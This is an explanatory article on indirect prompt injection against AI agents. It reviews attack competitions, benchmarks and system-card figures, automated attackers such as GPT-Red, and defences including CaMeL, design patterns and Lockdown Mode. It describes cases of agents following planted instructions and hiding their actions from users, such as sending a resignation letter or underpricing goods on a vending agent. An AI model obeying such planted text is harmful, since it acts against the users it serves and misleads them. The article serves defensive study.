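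### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition held in late 2025. Gray Swan ran it with help from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government institutes in Britain and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

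Each of the 41 scenarios began with a conversation already under way. In one, a user has asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant writes the body of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant tries to make the assistant mark a different email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the actions, and a language model judged the reply.

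The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these figures would be higher if they included attacks that the model's reply did not conceal. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply hid it in only about half of those cases. Opus 4.5 hid it in about a quarter of the cases where it took the action. A user might notice some of the excluded attacks, but only after the agent has acted.

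The success rate also depends on which attacks are counted. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted succeeded.

The rate per scenario is higher still. Opus 4.5 fell at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, or 35%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell in all 37. (The organisers left out four scenarios from a trial round.)

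In 2022 and 2023, more capable models were often easier to attack. In the study by Dziemian and colleagues, they were slightly harder to attack, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on a test of advanced science questions, but 8.5% of attack attempts succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The researchers concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

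They also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Better training seems to stop the simpler attacks, while the attacks that still succeed exploit weaknesses that many models share. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

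The competition was easier in some ways than a real attack. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked AI companies to turn off their filters. But the agent had only one turn, so participants could not use a longer exchange to weaken its resistance.

Most models also ran with their reasoning switched off, which may have made them less resistant to attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on Kimi K2 both ways, they succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without.

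### The arithmetic of trying again

If every attempt has the same probability of success *p*, and the attempts are independent, then the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed, even when the success rate per attempt is low. If attempts are independent, 100 attempts at Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% would succeed at least once about 39% of the time. Ten attempts at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5% would succeed at least once about 59% of the time.

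Real attempts are not independent, though, and another test of Opus 4.5 shows how far this can throw off the calculation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks:

| Number of attempts | Success if attempts were independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
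| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly overestimates the success rate for 100, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Attacks succeed in the easy scenarios within the first few attempts, so further attempts can raise the rate only by succeeding in the hard ones, which may never happen. In an extreme case where attacks always succeed in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100.

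Attempts also resemble one another. If a model has learned to ignore a certain kind of message, 50 variations on it may all fail for the same reason.

Attackers can reuse a method that works, so later attempts may succeed more often than earlier ones. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, which suggests no general improvement over time. But for several models the success rate increased after a few thousand attempts, perhaps because participants had found an effective method and started applying it elsewhere.

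Published rates for Opus 4.5 alone thus run from 0.5% to 63%, and a company could accurately quote either figure. The single-attempt rates differ because the competition counted every attempt, including failures, while the benchmark used attacks chosen for their strength.

### Longer tasks in INFUSE

The October 2026 benchmark *INFUSE* gave agents whole jobs to finish, such as fixing a program or setting up a server, instead of a single turn. It combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks, placing the instructions in files, file names and command output. It tested 19 models in 26,220 runs without added defences.

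The earlier average of 19.6% comes from a language model that read the record of each run and judged whether the attack had influenced the agent. A program that looked for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file or a changed password, found that attacks succeeded in 15.4% of runs on average. The two methods sometimes gave very different results for individual models.

By the language model's count, the attack success rate per run ranged from 3.2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Sonnet 4.6 kept hitting a spending limit that cut its runs short, so its low rate is not evidence of good resistance. By the program's count, attacks succeeded in 11.4% of Sonnet 4.6's runs.

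An attack can go unnoticed because the model may still complete the user's task. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed the task in 94.3% of runs under attack, yet the attack succeeded in 26.3%. It often treated the planted instruction as another step in the task, so it followed the instruction and finished the task as well. Every model refused outright in 1% of runs or fewer.

The software around the model also affected the results. The researchers took attacks that had worked in their main tests with the agent program Mini-SWE-Agent and replayed them in two commercial programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. With the same model, task and attack, 102 of 456 (22%) succeeded again. Some of that drop is probably chance, since they replayed only attacks that had already worked once and a model's behaviour varies from run to run, but a rate measured in one program may still not hold in another.

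Written warnings helped more than the early experiments would suggest. On selected tasks that were especially vulnerable, instructions to resist injections cut the average attack success rate per run from 58.2% to 14.3% across five models. Two separate screening models left it at about 44%. Reflection gave its agents a short policy that, on one set of tasks, cut the attack success rate against Inkling 1T, the weakest model in its tests, from 43.4% to 1.1%.

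Current models may follow such warnings better than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did because developers have since trained them to give the system prompt priority. But Reflection's test used one fixed attack, and according to its report, the result does not apply to attackers who adapt to the policy.

### What the system cards report

AI companies release most major models with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has some of the best results so far. On OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut failures by a factor of 18.

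The card also gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks taken from competitions held in 2026. For an average scenario, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the 2025 competition was also 8.5%, but for a single attempt, so it and Astra are far from equally resistant.

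Anthropic's results depend heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports these figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | None | 200 | 0% |
| Operating a computer on screen | None | 1 | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer on screen | None | 200 | 78.6% |
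| Operating a computer on screen | On | 200 | 57.1% |

The last two rows compare a model without safeguards to a setup closer to a real product. The safeguards helped, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time. The zero for coding is encouraging for programmers, but it is little evidence that an agent can book a hotel safely.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. On Anthropic's own tests of coding and computer use, however, Mythos 5 did better than one of the company's earlier models but worse than another.

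Google's published results show a similar improvement from a much worse starting point. In a test with an email assistant, an attack that kept revising its wording succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, they worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that progress continued. The result for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in *INFUSE* shows that a smaller model with a similar name may not be as resistant.

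These figures aren't comparable across companies because each company chooses its own tests, and even the Gray Swan benchmarks use different attacks and numbers of attempts. Comparisons of models within one test are more reliable, and mostly show newer flagship models resisting attacks better than older ones.

### Training against an automated attacker

Much of this improvement probably comes from adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it to resist the attacks that work. Human testers are too slow to produce enough examples, so companies have built models that write the injections. Wallace and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2024 to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank its instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) described training Gemini on a large set of automatically generated injections that tried to obtain sensitive information. The correct response was to carry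 on with the user's original request.

In December 2025, OpenAI described a more capable attacker that it had built to test the agent in its Atlas browser. The agent can click, type and visit pages on a user's behalf, so a successful injection could cause harmful actions as well as a bad answer. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when an attack worked.

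The attacker could also test an injection before settling on it. It sent a draft to a simulator, which predicted how the browser agent would respond and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker used this record to revise the draft, and could repeat the process several times. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hoped its attacker would find weaknesses before criminals did.

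In one case, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox that instructed the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation instead. OpenAI says other attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that some used methods its human testers had not found. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The post gives no success rates from before or after this training, so it does not show how much safer the agent became.

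### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a successor that attacks a much wider range of systems. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while a varied group of defending models earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks, so the defenders could not do well just by refusing to work. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

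Each training scenario specified which text GPT-Red controlled, such as an email or a banner on a web page, and what would count as success. OpenAI used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it had for some of its largest training runs of this type. It then used the finished attacker's injections to train GPT-5.6 and kept GPT-Red private.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios by recreating those from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. GPT-Red found at least one successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side made. An automated attacker can probably make far more attempts than a person, which may explain part of the gap.

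Dziemian and colleagues described the success rates in their competition as an upper bound, because the participants knew more about their targets than real attackers usually would. But the participants' skill and patience also limited what they found, so a stronger attacker with the same information could break many more scenarios.

GPT-Red also succeeded outside a simulation, against Vendy, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then attacked the real agent. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. This is a single case, but it shows that an attacker can develop an injection on a copy and then use it on the real system.

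The training had a large effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI also reports that the model's other abilities did not suffer, whereas the retrained GPT-5-Mini in Guo and colleagues' earlier experiment became slightly worse at ordinary conversation.

The 0.05% figure covers only direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. If the 96.23% in the GPT-6 Astra card refers to GPT-5.6 Sol, as it appears to, that model failed on 3.77% of indirect injections, about 75 times the rate for direct ones. The higher figure is the relevant one when someone asks a chatbot to summarise a stranger's web page.

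Some types of attack can also succeed much more often than the average suggests. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of direct injection that imitates the model's own reasoning and succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI says only that the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%. That is a big improvement, but the rate for this type of attack could still be far above 0.05%.

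GPT-5.6 Sol's training included attacks from GPT-Red, so a low failure rate against GPT-Red was to be expected. The results on Gray Swan's attacks, where the model had an estimated 27% chance of failing within 15 attempts, are better evidence that the training carries over to other attackers.

### What the figures leave out

Developers produce many of these figures by testing their own models, and they decide which tests to publish. Outside testing helps, but it isn't entirely independent of the developers. Anthropic proposed the 2025 competition and advised on its design, and its models did best. Participants saw only random names for the models, so there is little reason to think they tried less hard to attack Claude.

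A more serious difficulty is that Gray Swan gives participating companies the attacks on their own models and on open ones, and the companies can train on them. Sharing the attacks helps companies improve their security, but a better score on a later Gray Swan benchmark may partly reflect familiarity with its methods.

Multi-turn injections are another gap in the testing. The competition's agents had a single turn, and the GPT-6 Astra card's multi-turn attackers tested jailbreaks, not injections. Yet OpenAI's research on self-copying injections included one that misdirected an agent through a chain of Slack messages. An agent that works for hours will read many documents, and an attacker may control several of them.

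The evidence on images is also limited. *INFUSE* tested only agents that work through text commands. The competition had eight scenarios in which agents worked from screenshots. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts in those scenarios, compared with 8.9% in scenarios where it used ordinary tools. For Opus 4.5, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%. But the participants' injections were text that appeared on the screen, so the results don't cover images altered to influence a model without a person noticing.

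No test can include an attack that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI says that as it scaled up its self-play training, it kept finding new threats that could break existing models. Dziemian and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt can easily get past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. Results against known attacks are therefore a better measure of how well a developer has dealt with past problems than of how a model will handle the next one.

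An average failure rate, even a correct one, doesn't show how dangerous a particular injection is. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21% could mean that every injection works about once in 476 attempts, or that one injection in 476 works every time and the others never do. In the second case, an attacker who can test injections on his own account would plant the one that works, and the hotel page could then mislead nearly everyone who asked for a summary.

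## Whether prompt injection can be fixed, and how damage is limited

Training has made injections fail more often, but nobody has published a way to stop them all. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The argument for this view has four steps:

1. Instructions and outside text reach the model through one channel, the context window.
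2. The model tells them apart using judgement it learned in training, not a fixed rule.
3. An attacker can keep changing a planted instruction until that judgement fails.
4. Nobody can therefore guarantee that a model will ignore every planted instruction.

Even if this is right, a model might resist nearly every attack, and the software around it might prevent harm from the attacks that succeed.

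### How databases solved a similar problem

A hotel's website might look up a booking by inserting a surname into a command in SQL, a language for working with databases. If the site simply joins the two, a visitor can type SQL instead of a surname, and the database may run it. Willison named prompt injection after this attack, which is called SQL injection.

Developers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. They send the database a command with an empty slot for a surname, and the database interprets the command before filling the slot. It then treats whatever the visitor types as a surname, even if the text looks like a command.

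*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places the two attacks in a family of security flaws that arise when control and data share a channel. Telephone networks once had the same weakness, because control tones travelled on the voice channel and callers could forge them. Narisetty and colleagues argue that, in the cases engineers have solved, enforcing a structure worked and trying to recognise malicious input did not.

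In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is misleading about how to fix it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database handles commands and data differently, so a parameterised query can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token. Marking some text as data, or training the model to give it less weight, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

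David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts they can fix this one. He advises them to limit the damage a confused model can do, and to avoid using a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on poorly protected databases. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add AI to most of their products.

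### Separate inputs for a language model

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes role markers and similar labels as useful but not "a hard security boundary". It suggests stronger separation, such as blocks of data that the model cannot treat as instructions.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that perfect protection is impossible without some such change. They consider models that convert trusted and untrusted text into the same kind of internal representation, and ask how accurately anything could tell from a representation which kind of text it came from. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

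*P* = ½(1 − TV).

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two distributions of representations differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 1% of the time. Some overlap is unavoidable because a word like "please" can appear in both a system prompt and a hotel review, and the model initially represents it the same way in both.

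But a model also uses the surrounding text and role markers to interpret words, and Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that representations including this context overlap. The property they call unattainable is that decisions, such as whether to use a tool, depend on the meaning of outside text and not its encoding. A model could have this property and still be vulnerable to injection, because it could follow every planted instruction regardless of encoding.

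Pant and colleagues also list designs their proof does not cover. A model could process trusted and untrusted text in separate components, or prevent untrusted text from influencing the parts that make decisions. A separate program could also authorise every action. Developers could therefore, in principle, change the single channel used in current chatbots. But a summary of the hotel page must still depend on the page, so separation could more easily stop a review from triggering an email than from slanting the summary.

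Another possibility is to clean the text before the model receives it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that if safe prompts shade gradually into dangerous ones, a filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly can't make every prompt safe. Suppose each prompt has a danger score and is safe only if its score is below a threshold. Some prompt then scores exactly at the threshold, with safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Because the filter leaves those safe prompts unchanged, it has to leave the borderline prompt unchanged too, even though that prompt isn't safe.

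The proof doesn't cover filters that block prompts outright, and it treats text as continuous, although real prompts differ by whole tokens. It shows that one kind of filter can't be perfect, but such a filter could still work well nearly all the time.

### Comparing the model to an employee

A model that has to rely on judgement resembles a person whom a fraudster is trying to deceive. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) develops this comparison with an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a routine message about staff changes, but it placed a harmful task among ordinary office work and claimed that the assistant had permission to do it.

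The attack worked in 50% of tests in which a user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails for information about a new-employee process. OpenAI doesn't say how many tests there were. A filter that looks for suspicious commands is unlikely to catch an email like this because, according to OpenAI, doing so is as difficult as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

A company knows that customers will sometimes lie to its support staff, so it limits the refunds that each employee can give. OpenAI similarly looks for combinations of a source and a sink. A source is something an attacker can use to influence the model, such as a web page, and a sink is an ability that could then do harm, such as sending data to a stranger. ChatGPT's link check restricts one such sink.

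Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so an attacker can rehearse a prompt injection on one copy before using it against others. Fraudsters can't rehearse this way on people, since a lie that fools one employee may not fool a colleague. However, a company can fix a weakness in every copy by retraining the model once and distributing the update. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says that using one will not always be feasible or affordable.

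### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

A model's learned judgement may become so reliable that nobody needs a guarantee. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Encryption comes with no absolute guarantee either, since an attacker could in theory guess the key.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that breaking good encryption takes more computation than current technology can provide. A defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day is not secure in that sense. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, similarly argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is not secure, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

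A low failure rate may also reflect weak testing. Researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Ten covered prompt injection, and the other two mainly covered jailbreaks.

The researchers used four methods of attack, all of which involved proposing text, scoring the results and revising the best candidates. One method calculated which changes to the text would help most. Another trained a language model by rewarding it for successful attacks. A third had a language model produce variations on the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded to their attacks.

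The researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence. The rates below are for automated attackers that could revise their text repeatedly:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate per test case |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised warning against jailbreaks | 98% |
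| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
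| MELON | Repeats the run with a dummy request and compares the actions | 95% |

A standard set of fixed attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The 95% rate against MELON was for an attacker who knew how it works, but an attacker who didn't still succeeded 76% of the time. The researchers also compared the automated search with human participants on a selection of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

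These results show what a determined attacker can eventually achieve, not how often a typical planted instruction works. Nasr and colleagues chose not to measure how much effort it took to break each defence. They also gave the automated attacker the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not have. The defences faced different tests, so their rates can't be used to rank them. Detectors do stop some unsophisticated attacks, so the researchers still recommend them as one layer of protection.

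The results also don't apply directly to the newest models. Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed collection of attacks didn't protect a model against new ones. In earlier work on image recognition, however, training against an attacker that kept improving did make models resistant, at least to the kinds of attack involved. OpenAI trains its models this way against GPT-Red. That is a good reason to expect its recent models to do better than these 12 defences, but the 0.05% figure still covers only one attacker.

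### The cost of repeated attempts

An attacker who has to adapt needs many attempts, which take time and can leave traces. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls because they may reveal someone still refining an attack. Practising on a weaker model first may not help the attacker much. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed commercial models in their competition.

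Attackers can test prompt injections on their own ChatGPT accounts, and an instruction they put on a popular page can then reach many users without extra work.

Making attacks harder still helps. Someone who wants a hotel summarized more favorably probably won't spend weeks on an attack, but someone who wants a company's confidential files might. No defense is guaranteed to stop prompt injection in current models, and how much this matters depends on what the model can do once an attack succeeds.

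### CaMeL: planning before reading

David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, a hotel guest can't send email from the user's account, so a model that has read the guest's review shouldn't be able to either.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a system that applies a similar idea more flexibly. It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model plans the work and never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

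Willison illustrates it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the contents are untrusted.
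3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address against a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. If not, the user has to approve it.

Suppose the email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an attacker. The quarantined model can't do this because it has no tools, and the program has no such step. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had no protection against that, but CaMeL tracks where the address came from, so it catches the substitution at the fourth step.

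The protection works even if the quarantined model follows the planted instruction. Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, nevertheless says that it doesn't fully solve prompt injection, partly because somebody has to write and maintain the policies.

### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

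Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack cases and 97 tasks in areas such as email and banking. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's creators reported that no injection covered by its guarantees succeeded and that it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the same model without it. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

Later tests found much larger losses in completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with its policies enforced, because they made many tasks impossible. In *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of five models.

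The differences may arise partly because *SecureClaw* and *The LLMbda Calculus* both present rival systems, and because *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to its test. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points to another possible reason. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists, so it needs an exact description of the format, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lack. A test without this information would understate CaMeL's potential usefulness. Even so, CaMeL could reduce the share of tasks completed by far more than the original seven percentage points.

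CaMeL also leaves some attacks open. A program can reveal a secret indirectly, for example if an error occurs only when the secret has a certain value, and CaMeL's creators demonstrated two similar leaks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan is fixed in advance, but a fake cookie notice could still mislead the agent about what was on the screen. Two models added as a check had difficulty telling fake notices from real ones without also flagging legitimate content.

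This defence does not cover corrupted summaries. If a user asks about a hotel, the program fetches the hotel's page, has the quarantined model summarise it and displays the result. An instruction planted in the page can distort that summary without causing any forbidden action.

Most systems of this type have been tested only against fixed attacks, as the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* were when they originally got good results. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each of an agent's actions against a set of rules. Progent cut the average attack success rate per test case from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack had a success rate of only 2.6%. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

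This evidence is encouraging but limited. The agent used a small open model, the researchers wrote only one adaptive attack, and that attack's milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it. The researchers also work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of this kind.

### Six design patterns

Developers can get some of the same protection from simpler designs if they give up on an agent that can do anything. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns:

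| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can't respond to anything it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads outside text | Planted text can change what an email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document, and the system combines their restricted answers | A document can still get a false answer about itself |
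| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text without using tools | The second model can return a false value, such as a wrong address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that controls every step, as in CaMeL | Planted text can still change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message once it has served its purpose | Text retrieved later can still contain an injection |

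If a user asks a plan-then-execute agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss's address before it opens the calendar. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can replace the schedule in the email with something embarrassing.

Context minimisation mainly addresses direct injection. A car dealer's chatbot might turn a customer's message into a database search for current offers, then delete the message before writing its reply. If the customer had also used the message to try to get a huge discount, that text would no longer be in the context window when the model quoted a price.

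Map-reduce can even limit corruption in some summaries. To find out whether hotel guests complain about noise, the system could give each review to a separate model that may answer only yes or no, and have conventional software count the answers. An instruction planted in one review could falsify only that review's answer. The count would be reliable unless the attacker had posted many reviews, but the user would lose the free-form description that makes a summary useful.

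These patterns suit products with a narrow purpose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

### Asking the user

Some requests require the assistant to base a decision on outside text. For example, a user might ask it to read an email and, if it is a meeting invitation, add the meeting to the calendar. CaMeL and several similar systems handle such cases by asking the user to approve the action.

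Approval makes a system more useful as well as safer. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, the researchers' own agent could complete tasks that its rules had blocked when approvals were allowed, although this weakened its security somewhat. ChatGPT's browser agent asks before taking certain consequential actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI advises users to check that the action is right and that any information to be shared is appropriate.

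Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions, and even experts are at risk. Willison cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged. An attacker can also target the approval step itself, as in the BrowserOS flaw.

Approval also can't protect people from a false summary, which involves no action to approve.

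### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that disables some features to make data theft harder. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations such as businesses, schools and healthcare providers. OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts on 4 June. It is meant for people who handle sensitive information, and OpenAI said at launch that most users didn't need it.

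OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page lists what the setting changes:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Uses only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images in replies | May not appear, and ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code created in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Can't connect to the network |
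| File downloads for data analysis | Off, although users can still upload files |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |
| Connected apps in managed workspaces | Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow |
| Memory, file uploads, conversation sharing and image generation | No change |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change |

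These limits target the last step of a data leak. A planted instruction might cause ChatGPT to try to open a web address that contains the user's private details. If ChatGPT can open only stored pages, no request goes to the attacker's server, so the attacker doesn't receive them. This works even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. Willison (2026) welcomed the setting, which restricts the third part of his "lethal trifecta", the ability to send data out.

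The protection is weaker where people need connected apps that can post messages or edit shared documents. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow such actions unless they are sure that only trusted people can see the results. Users with personal accounts can also switch the setting off for a single chat.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that on 18 September OpenAI fixed a flaw that could have let attackers bypass these protections.

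Lockdown Mode doesn't stop ChatGPT from reading planted instructions. OpenAI warns that instructions in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. A stored copy of the hotel page would include the guest's review, so the user could still get a corrupted summary.

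## What users risk in practice

Whether an ordinary user needs Lockdown Mode depends partly on whether anyone is trying to attack them. Most published attacks on chatbots are researchers' demonstrations, which show what could happen to a user but not that it has happened. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four such demonstrations in ten days in July 2026, including one against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

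An instruction that a stranger planted on a real website is evidence of an attempted attack, but it doesn't show that a chatbot read the instruction, obeyed it or harmed anyone.

### Searching the web for planted instructions

In 2024, the security company Kaspersky looked for prompt injections by entering well-known injection phrases into search engines and searching its own collections of scam pages and emails, according to its research site, Securelist. It found the wording on just under a thousand pages and sorted the real injections among them into four groups. Job applicants praised themselves to recruiters' software, businesses advertised their products, opponents of AI protested, and people on social media mocked accounts they took for bots. Kaspersky found no scam page or spam email that used an injection for a malicious purpose, and it called the more serious threats largely theoretical.

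Larger surveys followed in March and April 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion web pages. It looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, used its Gemini model to flag passages that seemed out of place, and had people check the results. Most of the first matches were articles about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, self-promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI tools away, including one that sent them to a page that never finished loading.

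Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, but reports no victims. The attempts were crude, and few used the methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

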